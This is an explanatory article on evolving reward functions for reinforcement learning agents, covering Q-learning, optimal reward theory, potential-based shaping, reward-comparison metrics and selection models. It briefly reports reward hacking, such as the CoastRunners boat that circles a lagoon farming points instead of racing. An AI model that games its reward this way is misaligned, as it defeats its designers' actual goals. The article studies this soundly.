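# Evolving reward functions so that agents learn to value the outcomes of their actions correctly

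## Reward, fitness and the two loops of the method

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize the total of the numerical rewards it receives. A reward function produces these rewards, and usually a person writes it. Some researchers instead use an evolutionary algorithm to search for one. The algorithm trains an agent with each candidate reward function, scores the agents by an external standard called fitness, and creates the next round of candidates from the reward functions whose agents scored best. The method has a biological precedent in natural selection, which shaped what animals find pleasant and painful. Researchers have used it to study where motivation comes from and to train robots.

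### Learning from reward

The small simulated world in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, shows the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. It is a six-by-six grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it stays half-open for one step, and the agent gets the food only if it eats on that step. The box then opens fully, any uneaten food escapes, and the agent must wait for the box to close again, which happens with probability 0.1 at each step.

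The *state* consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry, the condition of each box, and whether there is food on the agent's square at a given moment. The agent's *actions* are moving in one of four directions, opening a box and eating. The *reward function* assigns a number to each state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and its *value function* is its learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a state or action, with later rewards counting somewhat less than immediate ones.

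The agent in this world learns by a standard rule called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate for what it has just done:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\left[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ (0.99 in this experiment) is the discount on later reward. Suppose the reward function gives 1 for a meal and 0 for everything else, all estimates start at zero, and α is 0.1. The first meal raises the estimate for eating at a half-open box from 0 to 0.1. The next time the agent opens a box, it receives no reward, but the best action in the state that follows now has an estimate of 0.1, so the estimate for opening rises to 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.01. Later the estimate for the step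 that brings the agent to the box rises a little too, followed by the estimates for earlier steps on the route. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a random one. After enough meals, it treats opening a box as good, although the reward function gives nothing for opening.

All of this takes r as given. Barto, Singh and Lewis stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most learning algorithms assume nothing about the reward function, except perhaps that its output stays within bounds. With enough experience and a suitably shrinking α, Q-learning's estimates are guaranteed to converge on the true values and its policy on the best one, but "true" and "best" are relative to the reward function in place. If the rewards were changed to 1 for opening a box and −1 for eating, the same rule would just as reliably produce an agent that opens boxes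 and leaves the food alone, and more training would only make it better at this.

### When the reward function is wrong

*Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what a reward function rewards and what its designer wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes a well-documented case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress round the course. The researchers trained an agent on the score, assuming it would reflect the goal of finishing.

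The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than any boat could by completing the course in the normal way. Circling earned more reward than finishing, so an agent that ranked circling higher had its estimates in the right order for the reward it received. Its behavior can therefore be explained without assuming that it learned badly.

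DeepMind (2020) treats the points in CoastRunners as a case of *reward shaping*, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. These added rewards can change which policy is best. One known exception is "potential-based" shaping. There, the agent gains a bonus for moving to a more promising state and loses it on moving back, so driving in a circle earns no net bonus. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the agent earned points from the targets in the lagoon on every lap.

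Rewarding an agent only for achieving the real goal is sometimes enough. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) recounts that the program that mastered the board game Go received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. But this can also be a poor way to teach. The OpenAI team that trained agents for Dota 2, a video game between teams of five, combined several signals from the game and weighted them partly by their own judgement of importance. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses, training was about ten times slower and stalled for a while in the middle. Rewarding intermediate progress can cause problems too. Sony's researchers rewarded their agent in the racing game Gran Turismo for progress along the track, and it learned to follow a fast opponent and collect its reward without risking a collision. They then added a reward for passing.

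These teams were already searching over reward functions by hand. They wrote one, trained an agent, watched it, changed the function and trained again. They judged the finished agent by a simple standard, whether it won, but that standard was a poor signal for teaching the agent. An evolutionary search can still use such a standard, even if it is late, rare and useless for learning, as long as someone can compute it once the agent's life is over.

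### Genetic algorithms and genetic programming

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it over successive generations. Each candidate has a *genome*, a string of numbers or symbols that encodes it. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Cheng and Jin, 2023) describes three operations. *Selection* keeps the candidates with better scores, *crossover* combines parts of two parents' genomes into a new one, and *mutation* makes random changes. The algorithm needs no gradient, so it doesn't have to calculate which small change to a genome would raise its score. This suits reward functions well, because a change to a reward function affects fitness only through what the agent then learns and does.

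In the two-box world, a reward function that ignores the agent's position consists of seven numbers, one for each possible combination of hunger and the state of the boxes. These numbers can serve as a genome. A mutation might raise the fourth number from −0.05 to −0.02, and a crossover might take the first three from one parent and the last four from another.

*Genetic programming* applies the same operations to genomes that are programs, often represented as trees. For example, a reward program might give 0.1 for each half-open box if the agent is hungry, and 0.7 otherwise. Crossover swaps a branch of this tree for a branch of another, and mutation might replace the 0.1 or the condition. Unlike with a list of numbers, the designer doesn't have to choose the form of the reward function beforehand, but the search space is much larger and most of the programs in it are useless.

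Recent systems keep this scheme and use a large language model to vary the candidates. In *EvoNav* (2026), a system for robot navigation, each candidate is written in Python, and the model mutates and crosses the candidates in a cycle of generating, evaluating and selecting. *R^2E* (2026) also treats its best reward functions as genotypes. The model takes the two best parents from an archive, recombines their components and mutates the result to produce one offspring.

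### The method step by step

Details vary from one study to the next, but the procedure runs roughly as follows.

1. The designer fixes a fitness function, a range of environments, a learning agent and a space of possible reward functions.
2. The algorithm draws a first population of reward functions, at random or as variations on a template.
3. For each reward function, a fresh agent with no useful value estimates enters an environment and learns there for a whole lifetime. Its reward function does not change during that time.
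4. The fitness function scores the record of that life. The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 in several environments and averages the scores.
5. The reward functions with the highest average fitness become parents.
6. Copying, mutation and crossover turn the parents into a new population.
7. Steps 3 to 6 repeat until fitness stops rising or the computing budget runs out. The result is the best reward function found, which can then train new agents.

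Step 3 is the *inner loop*, in which an agent learns within one lifetime. The *outer loop* contains it and selects among reward functions. Only the reward function passes to the next generation, so what an agent has learned is lost when it dies.

The outer loop can use search methods other than a genetic algorithm. Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular learner the highest expected fitness over a range of environments, and leave open how to find it. For the boxes experiment, they tried 54,000 reward functions in a coarse but nearly exhaustive search, averaging fitness over 200 sampled environments. That makes 10.8 million lifetimes of 10,000 steps or more, before counting the different learner settings they also tried. This is feasible on a grid of 36 squares but not in a robot simulator, which is why larger searches use selection to avoid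 unpromising reward functions. Even for the boxes, Barto and colleagues point to genetic programming as a more sophisticated search method.

### Fitness, reward and learned value

All three of these quantities measure how good something is, and readers new to the subject easily mistake one for another.

| | What it scores | Where it comes from | During one life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | A whole life, or a finished policy | The designer; in nature, reproductive success | Fixed, and the learning rule does not use it |
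| Reward | States, actions or outcomes, one at a time | The outer loop | Fixed, and the agent receives it at every step |
| Learned value | States or actions, by the reward likely to follow | The inner loop | Changes with experience |

In the boxes experiment, fitness was the number of meals in a lifetime. In the version where food was available throughout, the best of the 54,000 reward functions gave a reward of 0.7 when the agent had just eaten and both boxes were open, and 0.3 when only one was. It also gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when a box was half-open, which adds nothing to fitness by itself. The learned values differed from both fitness and reward. This reward function ignored position, so only the value function held what the agent learned about where the boxes were and which way to walk. Only the learner used the discount γ, so a meal at the end of life added as much to fitness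 as one at the start.

An agent's *valuation* of an outcome, meaning how good or bad the agent treats it as being, can come from its reward function or from learning. The agent valued a half-open box partly because its reward function rewarded that outcome directly and partly because it had learned that a meal follows. Singh and colleagues compare the first source to what psychologists call primary reward, such as the taste of food, and the second to secondary reward, such as the sound of a tin opening.

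Opening boxes is how the agent gets fed, so rewarding half-open boxes was not a *wrong association*, a term for a positive score on an outcome that lowers fitness or a negative score on one that raises it. But the size of the reward mattered. Some of the other reward functions in the search led agents to value opening boxes so highly that they kept both boxes open even more of the time and did not stop to eat after opening one.

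Researchers can also evolve policies directly, and Bai and colleagues trace that work back to early attempts to evolve the weights and wiring of neural networks. The genome then specifies what to do in each state, and the agent needs no representation of what is good. Scoring a candidate takes less computation because the agent does not have to spend a lifetime learning first. But a fixed rule for walking to the north-east corner fails when the boxes are elsewhere, and a policy that covered all six possible layouts would need some memory and a search routine. A reward for opening boxes works in every layout, and the agent learns the route. Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what stays the same across environments and the value function to capture what is particular to one.

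This flexibility is also a risk, because an agent with an evolved reward function keeps learning after selection has ended, possibly in places that no earlier generation encountered, and will pursue whatever the function rewards there. The outer loop offers limited protection. It receives only one fitness score per life, and an error in the reward function affects that score only if it changes what the agent does. The score is also only as good as the fitness function that produces it. If someone had evolved reward functions for CoastRunners with the game's points as fitness, selection would have favoured the ones that sent the boat to the lagoon, whereas using finishing position as fitness would have selected against them.

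It is an open question when an agent trained this way learns to value outcomes correctly by the external standard. For this to happen, the reward function must score outcomes in line with their effect on fitness, and the agent must learn accurate values from those scores. High fitness alone does not show that either condition holds, because an agent can do well with mistaken values that were never tested during its lifetime.

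## What theory says about the best reward function

Some agents do best with mistaken values. This claim depends on what "best" means, which Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formally defined in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*

### The optimal reward function

The optimal reward function, written r*, is the solution to a search problem:

$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

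In the formula, the history h records every observation and action in one agent's life, and the fitness function F turns that history into a single number. The learner A is everything about the agent except its reward function, including its learning rule, memory, state representation and settings such as the learning rate. A(r) is this learner with the reward function r. It lives in an environment E drawn from a distribution P. The two 𝔼 symbols denote averages over the random draw of the environment and the chance events of a life. R_A is the set of reward functions the agent can represent, and r* is the member of that set with the highest average fitness.

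A reward function's score in this formula does not depend directly on whether it rates outcomes truthfully. If the learner has a longer memory or a different learning rule, the same r leads to different life histories, and another reward function may score best. The best reward function may also change when P changes, because one that suits common environments may fail in rare ones.

Singh and colleagues also single out the *fitness-based reward function*, which translates fitness into reward as directly as possible, so that an agent's total reward over its life equals its fitness. They require R_A to contain it, which means the search can always choose it. By definition, then, r* never does worse than the fitness-based reward, but this doesn't establish when r* does better, or by how much.

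*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) describes how to search for r* during an agent's life, instead of over generations, by following a gradient to adjust the reward function.

### A forager that looks one step ahead

Suppose an agent has ten steps to live and starts at a bush, where eating adds 1 to its fitness at each step. Eating at a grove two moves away adds 5 per step, and walking adds nothing. The agent knows the immediate reward of each action but looks only one step ahead, so it always takes the action that has the highest immediate reward.

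With fitness as its reward, the agent compares 1 for eating with 0 for walking, so it stays at the bush all its life and scores 10. If it also gets a reward of 2 for each move toward the grove, it prefers walking (2) to eating (1) at the bush, and going on (2) to going back (0) at the halfway point. It reaches the grove after two steps, eats there for the remaining eight and scores 8 × 5 = 40. The new reward function is very inaccurate about what things are worth, because it rates a step toward the grove at twice a meal from the bush even though the step provides no food. Yet this agent scores four times as much with it as with the accurate one.

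If the grove is empty, the agent with the bonus still walks there and scores 0. It never gets back to the bush, because at the halfway point the bonus always favors the grove. In that world the bonus is a wrong association. If the grove is full with probability p, the agent with the bonus scores 40p on average, while the agent with the fitness-based reward always scores 10. The bonus is therefore better only when p is above one quarter.

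The best reward function depends on the learner as much as on the world. An agent that looks three steps ahead needs no bonus to set off for the grove, because two moves and a meal there are worth 5, while three meals at the bush are worth 3. An agent that plans over its whole life and knows whether the grove is full gets the best possible score with fitness alone as its reward, which is 40 if the grove is full and 10 if it is empty. The bonus could only harm this agent. If the grove were empty, the agent would maximize its reward by taking at least two steps away from the bush to collect bonuses, and its fitness would be at most 8.

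### Why limited agents gain from a distorted reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turn this observation into a general argument. They question the assumption, made in most research on artificial agents, that an agent's goals should be the same as its designer's. When an agent's computation is limited, letting the designer choose any reward cannot lower the best achievable score on the designer's own goal, because that goal is still among the options, and may well raise it. Without the limit, an agent could carry out any mapping from histories to actions, including the best one for the designer's goal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a separate reward then brings no gain, and that it becomes less useful as agents become less limited.

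Singh and colleagues quote a related conclusion about human preferences from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent that fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world would do strictly better if it cared only about having as many descendants as possible than if it also cared about eating and sex. Caring about these intermediate steps has evolutionary value when the agent lacks that understanding.

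To test the argument, Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird lived on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors and could see a worm at the end of one of them. When it ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and the bird never needed to look more than eight steps ahead to reach one. The alternative reward functions combined a reward for eating with a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current location. The researchers searched for the best combination at each planning depth from 0 to 9.

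At planning depth 0, the bird acted at random whatever its reward. At depth 8 or more, rewarding only worms was optimal. Between these depths, the added reward for novelty helped greatly. It made the bird search systematically when the worm lay beyond its planning horizon. In some cases, a bird with the best reward function did as well as one that planned two steps further but was rewarded only for worms. Sorg and colleagues expect the same pattern for other kinds of limit, with the largest benefit somewhere in the middle.

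Another of their experiments concerned an agent with a faulty model. Its location sensor could not distinguish the two squares of a dark room. With worms as the only reward, the agent kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because it expected to sometimes come out on the other. The best reward function heavily penalized places where the agent's predictions had been failing. With that penalty, the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138, close to the 0.0903 of the best agent that avoids the room. The penalty helped by compensating for the agent's faulty model, since the room itself was harmless.

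These experiments only partly support the argument. Finding the best settings for a limited agent is usually intractable, so the researchers compared against an agent whose settings they had chosen themselves, and better settings might have narrowed the gap. They also picked the components of the reward with the agent's weakness in mind. The last experiment partly addresses the concern about settings. In a standard task called Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, the researchers varied how finely the agent divided the possible positions and speeds. From many starting points, improving the reward function raised performance more than improving that resolution.

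### Potential-based shaping

Some additions to a reward function are harmless to any agent that finds the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which ones. Let Φ, called the *potential*, be any function that assigns a number to each state. Replace the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

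where γ is again the discount. Every policy that was optimal under R is optimal under R′, and the reverse is also true. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along a path of T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Each potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The potential of the starting state does not depend on what the agent does. If the agent's life never ends and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero. The bonuses therefore change every policy's total by the same amount and do not change how the policies rank.

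Conversely, any added reward that does not have this form changes the optimal policies for some combination of environment and original reward. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to additions of this kind.

The forager's bonus is one of them, because it has no penalty for walking back. An agent could walk back and forth and collect 2 on every round trip. Potentials of 0 at the bush, 2 at the halfway point and 4 at the grove would fix this by subtracting 2 for each move back (with γ = 1 for simplicity). The short-sighted agent would still walk to a full grove and score 40.

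But the theorem doesn't help this agent when the grove is empty. The agent walks there as before, finds that it would now lose 2 by leaving, and stays until it dies with a score of 0. The theorem is about policies that are optimal for the reward function, and an agent that looks one step ahead doesn't find them. A short life also causes a problem, because the last term no longer vanishes. With an empty grove, an agent that planned over all ten steps would eat eight times and spend its last two steps walking, for a reward of 8 + 4 = 12 and a fitness of 8. To prevent that, the reward function would have to subtract the final potential at death.

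Singh and colleagues see a deeper limitation, which is that potential-based shaping can speed up learning but cannot permanently change behavior. Earlier work had shown that such shaping is equivalent to starting the learner with different value estimates, which experience gradually overwrites. Yet an agent that cannot see its food, for example, may have to keep exploring all its life, and if its own planning would never lead it to do so, the reward function has to change which policy is optimal. The best reward for a limited agent may therefore lie outside the additions that the theorem guarantees will leave the optimal policy unchanged.

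### Why fitness cannot single out one reward function

There are infinitely many potentials, so every reward function has infinitely many others with the same optimal policies. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number makes no difference to these policies either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two changes into a definition and call two reward functions equivalent if

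$$R_2 = \lambda\,R_1 + B_\Phi, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

where R₁ and R₂ are the two reward functions, λ is the positive number and B_Φ is the potential-based bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For a given set of states, actions and discount factor, equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policies regardless of where the agent starts or what its actions lead to. Adding a constant to every reward gives an equivalent function, because it corresponds to using the same potential in every state.

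The sign of a reward therefore means little by itself. Adding 2 to every reward turns a penalty of −1 into a reward of +1 without changing the optimal policy. In one version of the boxes experiment, the best reward function that Singh and colleagues found gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise, which encouraged the agent to open boxes. Identifying a wrong association requires comparing an outcome's reward with the rewards for the alternatives. Adding a constant does matter if the agent can influence how long it lives, because an extra reward at every step makes a longer life worth more.

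*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter standard, under which two reward functions must rank all policies in the same order. This happens exactly when the reward functions differ only by potential-based shaping, positive scaling and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution shifts reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose that searching a bush yields berries half the time. One reward function gives 2 for berries and 0 for finding nothing, and another gives 1 either way. An agent will search the bush equally readily under both, even though only the first gives more reward for berries than for nothing. The two would affect the agent's behaviour differently only if the odds changed, for example if the bush started to bear fruit more often.

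For a limited agent, the set of interchangeable reward functions is even larger. The forager that looks one step ahead behaves the same way whether the bonus for walking is 1.1, 2 or 100, so selection doesn't favor any of these values. But an error in the reward function that is harmless to one learner can ruin a more capable one. With a bonus of 100, an agent that plans over its whole life paces back and forth on the path for all ten steps. It earns 600 in bonuses from six moves forward and four back, and starves beside a full grove.

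Selection can sometimes favor one equivalent reward function over another, because agents may learn from them at different speeds. In the boxes experiment, a small negative reward for hunger made untried actions look better than familiar ones, which encouraged exploration. Rewarding meals and giving zero for hunger did much worse. In such a case, the outer loop would favor the negative reward because it is easier to learn from, not because it is more accurate.

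### Measuring how well a reward function matches the standard

The most readily available measure of a reward function is the fitness that an agent achieves with it, since the outer loop already computes this. But Gleave and colleagues point out that judging a reward function by a trained agent's behavior can make a correct one look bad if the learner fails to optimize it, or a wrong one look good if its errors never affect what the agent does. Suppose that the correct order of three outcomes, from best to worst, is A, B, C, and an agent's reward function ranks them A, C, B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as A is available, but once A is out of reach, it chooses C, the worst of the three.

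They found a case of this when they trained two versions of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from an expert's behavior while training a policy alongside it. In a simulated maze, the policies trained alongside the inferred reward functions got average scores of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as the −5.19 of an agent trained on the true reward. When the researchers trained new agents on the same inferred reward functions, the scores fell to −27.3 and −30.7. The reward functions were apparently reliable only along the paths that the first policies took. An outer loop that trains a new agent on each reward function would catch this failure, but it would still miss the error in the order A, C, B if A was always available.

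A second approach compares the reward values themselves with true fitness. The *reinforcement correlation* is the correlation, across states, between an evolved reward function's output and the true fitness of those states. It is 1 for a perfect match up to scale and an added constant, 0 for no linear relation and −1 for a complete reversal. It is easy to interpret, but computing it requires knowing the true fitness of every state, and a few extreme values can dominate it. For example, if three foods have true values of 10, 1 and −1 and a reward function assigns them 10, −1 and 1, the correlation is 0.94, even though the reward function has the wrong sign for two of the three foods.

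A reward function can also correlate more strongly with fitness than another but lead the agent to achieve less fitness. The forager has six possible steps: eating at the bush or leaving it, going on or back from the halfway point, and eating at the grove or leaving it. Across these steps, the fitness-based reward has a correlation of 1 with fitness, and the short-sighted agent achieves a fitness of 10 with it. The same agent achieves 40 with the reward function that has the bonus of 2, although its correlation is only about 0.86.

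Another test checks only whether the reward function ranks outcomes in the right order. It would detect the swapped pair among the three foods, however large any single value is. But the right order does not always produce the right behavior. Suppose the reward is 1 for a meal at the bush and 1.1 for a meal at the grove. The order is correct, yet an agent that plans over all ten steps will stay at the bush, because ten meals there bring a reward of 10 and eight at the grove bring only 8.8. It loses three quarters of the fitness it could have had.

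The numerical distance between two reward functions does not measure how similarly they order policies. Skalse and colleagues note that multiplying a reward function by a large enough positive number moves it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it orders policies. A reward function scaled down to nearly zero is numerically almost identical to its negative, but the two order policies in opposite ways.

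Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to avoid this. It first converts each reward function into a standard form in which any potential-based shaping cancels out:

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\,m(s') - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for moves out of state s, with the action and the next state drawn at random, and m̄ is the average of m over randomly drawn states. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the reward for every move out of s. Subtracting m(s) undoes this change, and the term with m(s′) does the same for s′. The last term removes what remains of any added constant. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exact opposites.

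In a small grid world, two reward functions led an agent along the same path past a cliff when its steps always went where it intended. The EPIC distance between them was 0.27, which revealed a difference that the agent's behavior did not. On slippery ground, their optimal policies differed, and one took a detour to avoid the risk of falling.

Gleave and colleagues also proved that EPIC limits *regret*, which is how much true reward an agent loses by optimizing the wrong reward function. The loss is at most

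$$16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true rewards and K is larger the more thinly the chosen transitions cover those that the optimal policies would make. With γ = 0.99, the number in front of the distance is already 1,600 times K‖R‖₂, so the guarantee has practical force only for very small distances. The experiments were more encouraging than the bound. In the maze, reward functions with a low distance from the true one trained good agents, even after the researchers had moved the wall.

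Skalse and colleagues are more critical of EPIC. They define regret differently, as the worst case over all pairs of policies, and show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on it. Their own distances give both, and tracked worst-case regret more closely in their experiments. Unlike EPIC, however, these distances require knowing how the environment responds to actions, and the bounds hold only for that environment. For an evolved reward function, the choice between EPIC and these distances depends on whether the agent will stay in the kind of environment in which the function evolved.

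All of these measures depend on which states are used to compare the reward functions. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage that was identical to the true one except near a remote spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward function was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's movements and 0.017 on random movements. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of the two, which reached the remote spot more often. Agents trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on the worst of the inferred reward functions.

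*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions on transitions outside their training data, where their output is inaccurate. An evolved reward function has the same weakness in states that no agent visited during selection. This should count against it only if the agent will eventually reach those states.

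## How selection removes wrong associations, and which ones it leaves

Suppose red berries are mildly poisonous and a forager's reward function gives +1 for eating one. The agent eats a red berry by accident, receives the reward, raises its estimate of the value of eating them, and soon seeks them out. Each berry lowers its fitness, so it ends its life less fit than an agent whose reward function penalizes the berries, and the outer loop makes fewer copies of its genome. Because the genome encodes the reward function, the wrong association becomes rarer too.

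*Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) describes the same process in animals. An animal that is innately drawn to harmful actions tends to perform them, so it is less likely to pass on the genes that made those actions attractive. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) simulates this process through births and deaths. Agents inherit a mutated copy of their parent's reward function, learn from it all their lives, and have more children if they keep up their energy.

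Because selection acts on the valuation only through behavior, how quickly an error disappears depends on how much fitness the resulting behavior costs.

### How fast a wrong association disappears

Let s be the share of its lifetime fitness that an agent loses through the wrong association. It is roughly the number of times the agent meets the outcome multiplied by the share lost each time. If a forager would otherwise collect 50 units of fitness, and it eats ten red berries that each reduce its fitness by one unit, s is 10/50, or 0.2. If red berries grow in only one environment out of a hundred, the average loss is a hundred times smaller, and s is 0.002.

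When genomes leave copies in proportion to their fitness, the odds of wrong to right genomes shrink by the factor 1 − s in each generation. After t generations,

$$\frac{\text{wrong}_t}{\text{right}_t} = (1-s)^t\;\frac{\text{wrong}_0}{\text{right}_0}$$

If half the population starts with the wrong association, about 1 percent still has it after 20 generations when s = 0.2, and about 49 percent when s = 0.002. Falling from one half to 1 percent takes about 21 generations at s = 0.2 and about 2,300 at s = 0.002. For small s, the number of generations needed is approximately the natural logarithm of the factor by which the odds change, divided by s, according to lecture notes from ICTS, a research institute in Bangalore.

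The agent's behavior partly determines the frequency in this calculation. A false liking makes the agent look for the berries, so it meets them more often than it would by wandering at random. An agent with a false dislike, such as one whose reward function penalizes nutritious nuts, soon learns to avoid them, and s then measures the meals it misses. In both cases the error does little harm until the agent has learned to act on it, so s is smaller when the agent learns slowly or has a short life.

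Some mistaken scores raise fitness, so s is negative and selection spreads them. In the experiments of Sorg and colleagues, for example, a penalty for a harmless dark room helped the agent with a faulty sensor.

Selection depends only on relative fitness, as UBC's biology course page *Models of Selection* explains, so it can only favor reward functions that the population already contains. If every agent likes red berries, they all lose the same 20 percent, and nothing changes until a mutation or crossover produces an agent that dislikes them.

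### Mutation keeps making new errors

Mutation also spoils reward functions that were right. Felsenstein (2019), in *Theoretical Evolutionary Genetics*, works out the balance between the two forces for organisms with a single copy of each gene, which is also how most of these algorithms store a reward function. Let q be the share of wrong genomes, p = 1 − q the share of right ones, and m the fraction of right genomes that mutation turns wrong in each generation. The average fitness of the population is 1 − sq, so selection raises the share of right genomes from p to p/(1 − sq). Mutation then removes a fraction m of them:

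$$p' = \frac{p\,(1-m)}{1-sq}$$

The share stops changing when 1 − m equals 1 − sq, which gives

$$q = \frac{m}{s}$$

With m = 0.01 and s = 0.2, the wrong share settles at 5 percent. Felsenstein's intuitive explanation is that a wrong copy has a risk s of elimination in each generation, so it lasts about 1/s generations. In this example that is five generations, so at any time the population holds about five generations' worth of new errors, at 1 percent each.

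If s is smaller than m, selection is too weak to maintain the right association. The formula then gives a share above 1, which is impossible. Because 1 − sq is always larger than 1 − m, the share with the right association falls in every generation until none is left.

| s | Wrong after 20 generations, without mutation | Generations from 50% to 1% wrong, without mutation | Wrong share in balance with m = 0.01 |
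|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 21 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 230 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 49% | 2,300 | 100% |

A wrong association lowers the population's average fitness by s times the share of agents that have it, or s × m/s, which equals m. If m is 1 percent, an error that reduces an agent's fitness by a fifth and one that reduces it by a fiftieth both lower the average by 1 percent, because the milder error is ten times as common.

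One-way mutation is a simplification. Felsenstein justifies it for serious errors, which are so rare that mutation has hardly any wrong copies to repair, but it is less suitable when selection is weak. If the association is the sign of a number, mutation may flip it equally often in either direction. With a rate of 0.01 both ways, the wrong share settles at 4.8 percent for s = 0.2, almost the same as with one-way mutation. For s = 0.002 it settles at about 48 percent, just under the 50 percent that mutation alone would produce.

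Mutation is much more frequent in evolutionary algorithms than in nature, which makes it harder for selection to remove wrong associations. In one of Felsenstein's examples, a gene mutates at a rate of one in ten million and the error reduces fitness by a thousandth, so the faulty version's share is only 0.0001. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) uses a rate of 0.01 for each gene in its simulations. At that rate, selection could not maintain a right association worth a thousandth of fitness if mutation only turned right associations into wrong ones. Evolutionary algorithms use high mutation rates because they have far fewer generations in which to find a solution. Batali and Grundy added a random number to nearly every inherited connection weight in most offspring. When these numbers were too large, the offspring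 of fit parents had little advantage over random networks, but making them too small risked the search settling early on a poor solution.

Errors also add up across a reward function. Suppose it contains 100 associations, each wrong in 5 percent of genomes, independently of the others. Then only about 0.6 percent of genomes (0.95¹⁰⁰) have all of them right. The designer usually keeps the best reward function found rather than a random one, which helps against serious errors. It helps much less against small ones, because they have little effect on an agent's rank.

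### Small populations and noisy scores

The formulas so far assume a population large enough for chance to average out. In a small one, a genome can spread or die out by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. Barton (2016) compares a new variant with advantage s to a new variant with disadvantage s. In a population of N single-copy genomes, the helpful variant is e^(2Ns) times as likely to take over. Batali and Grundy's populations had 60 agents. With s = 0.002, the ratio is e^0.24, so a correction is only about 1.3 times as likely to replace an error as an error is to replace a correct score. In a population of 1,000, which Kozielska and Weissing used, the ratio is about 55. For an error with s = 0.2, even a population of 60 is large enough for selection to outweigh chance.

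Noise in the fitness scores has a similar effect. Suppose luck makes an agent's score vary by about 20 percent of the average from one life to the next. For the noise in a comparison of two reward functions to be as small as the difference between them, the outer loop has to average two lives for each function if s is 0.2, but 20,000 if s is 0.002. Biologists have the same difficulty. According to UBC, differences below 0.005 are hard to measure even in a highly controlled experiment with bacteria. Kozielska and Weissing removed some of the luck by presenting all agents with the same food items in the same order.

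Many algorithms select by rank instead of copying genomes in proportion to fitness. *Learning and Evolution* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1999) describes an experiment in which the best 20 of 100 agents each left five copies and the rest left none. Under such a rule, a tiny loss of fitness can leave a genome with no copies if it moves the agent from 20th place to 21st, while a large loss has no effect if the agent stays in the top 20. The values of s above then give only a rough idea of how fast selection acts.

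### Errors that survive

Because s is frequency times harm, an outcome can be deadly but so rare that it barely affects the scores. If one agent in a thousand comes across a lethal mushroom and loses half of its lifetime fitness by eating it, s is 0.0005. That is a twentieth of the mutation rate in the examples above, so selection cannot keep a dislike of the mushroom in the population. For an outcome that no agent meets, s is zero, and mutation and drift alone determine its score in the reward function.

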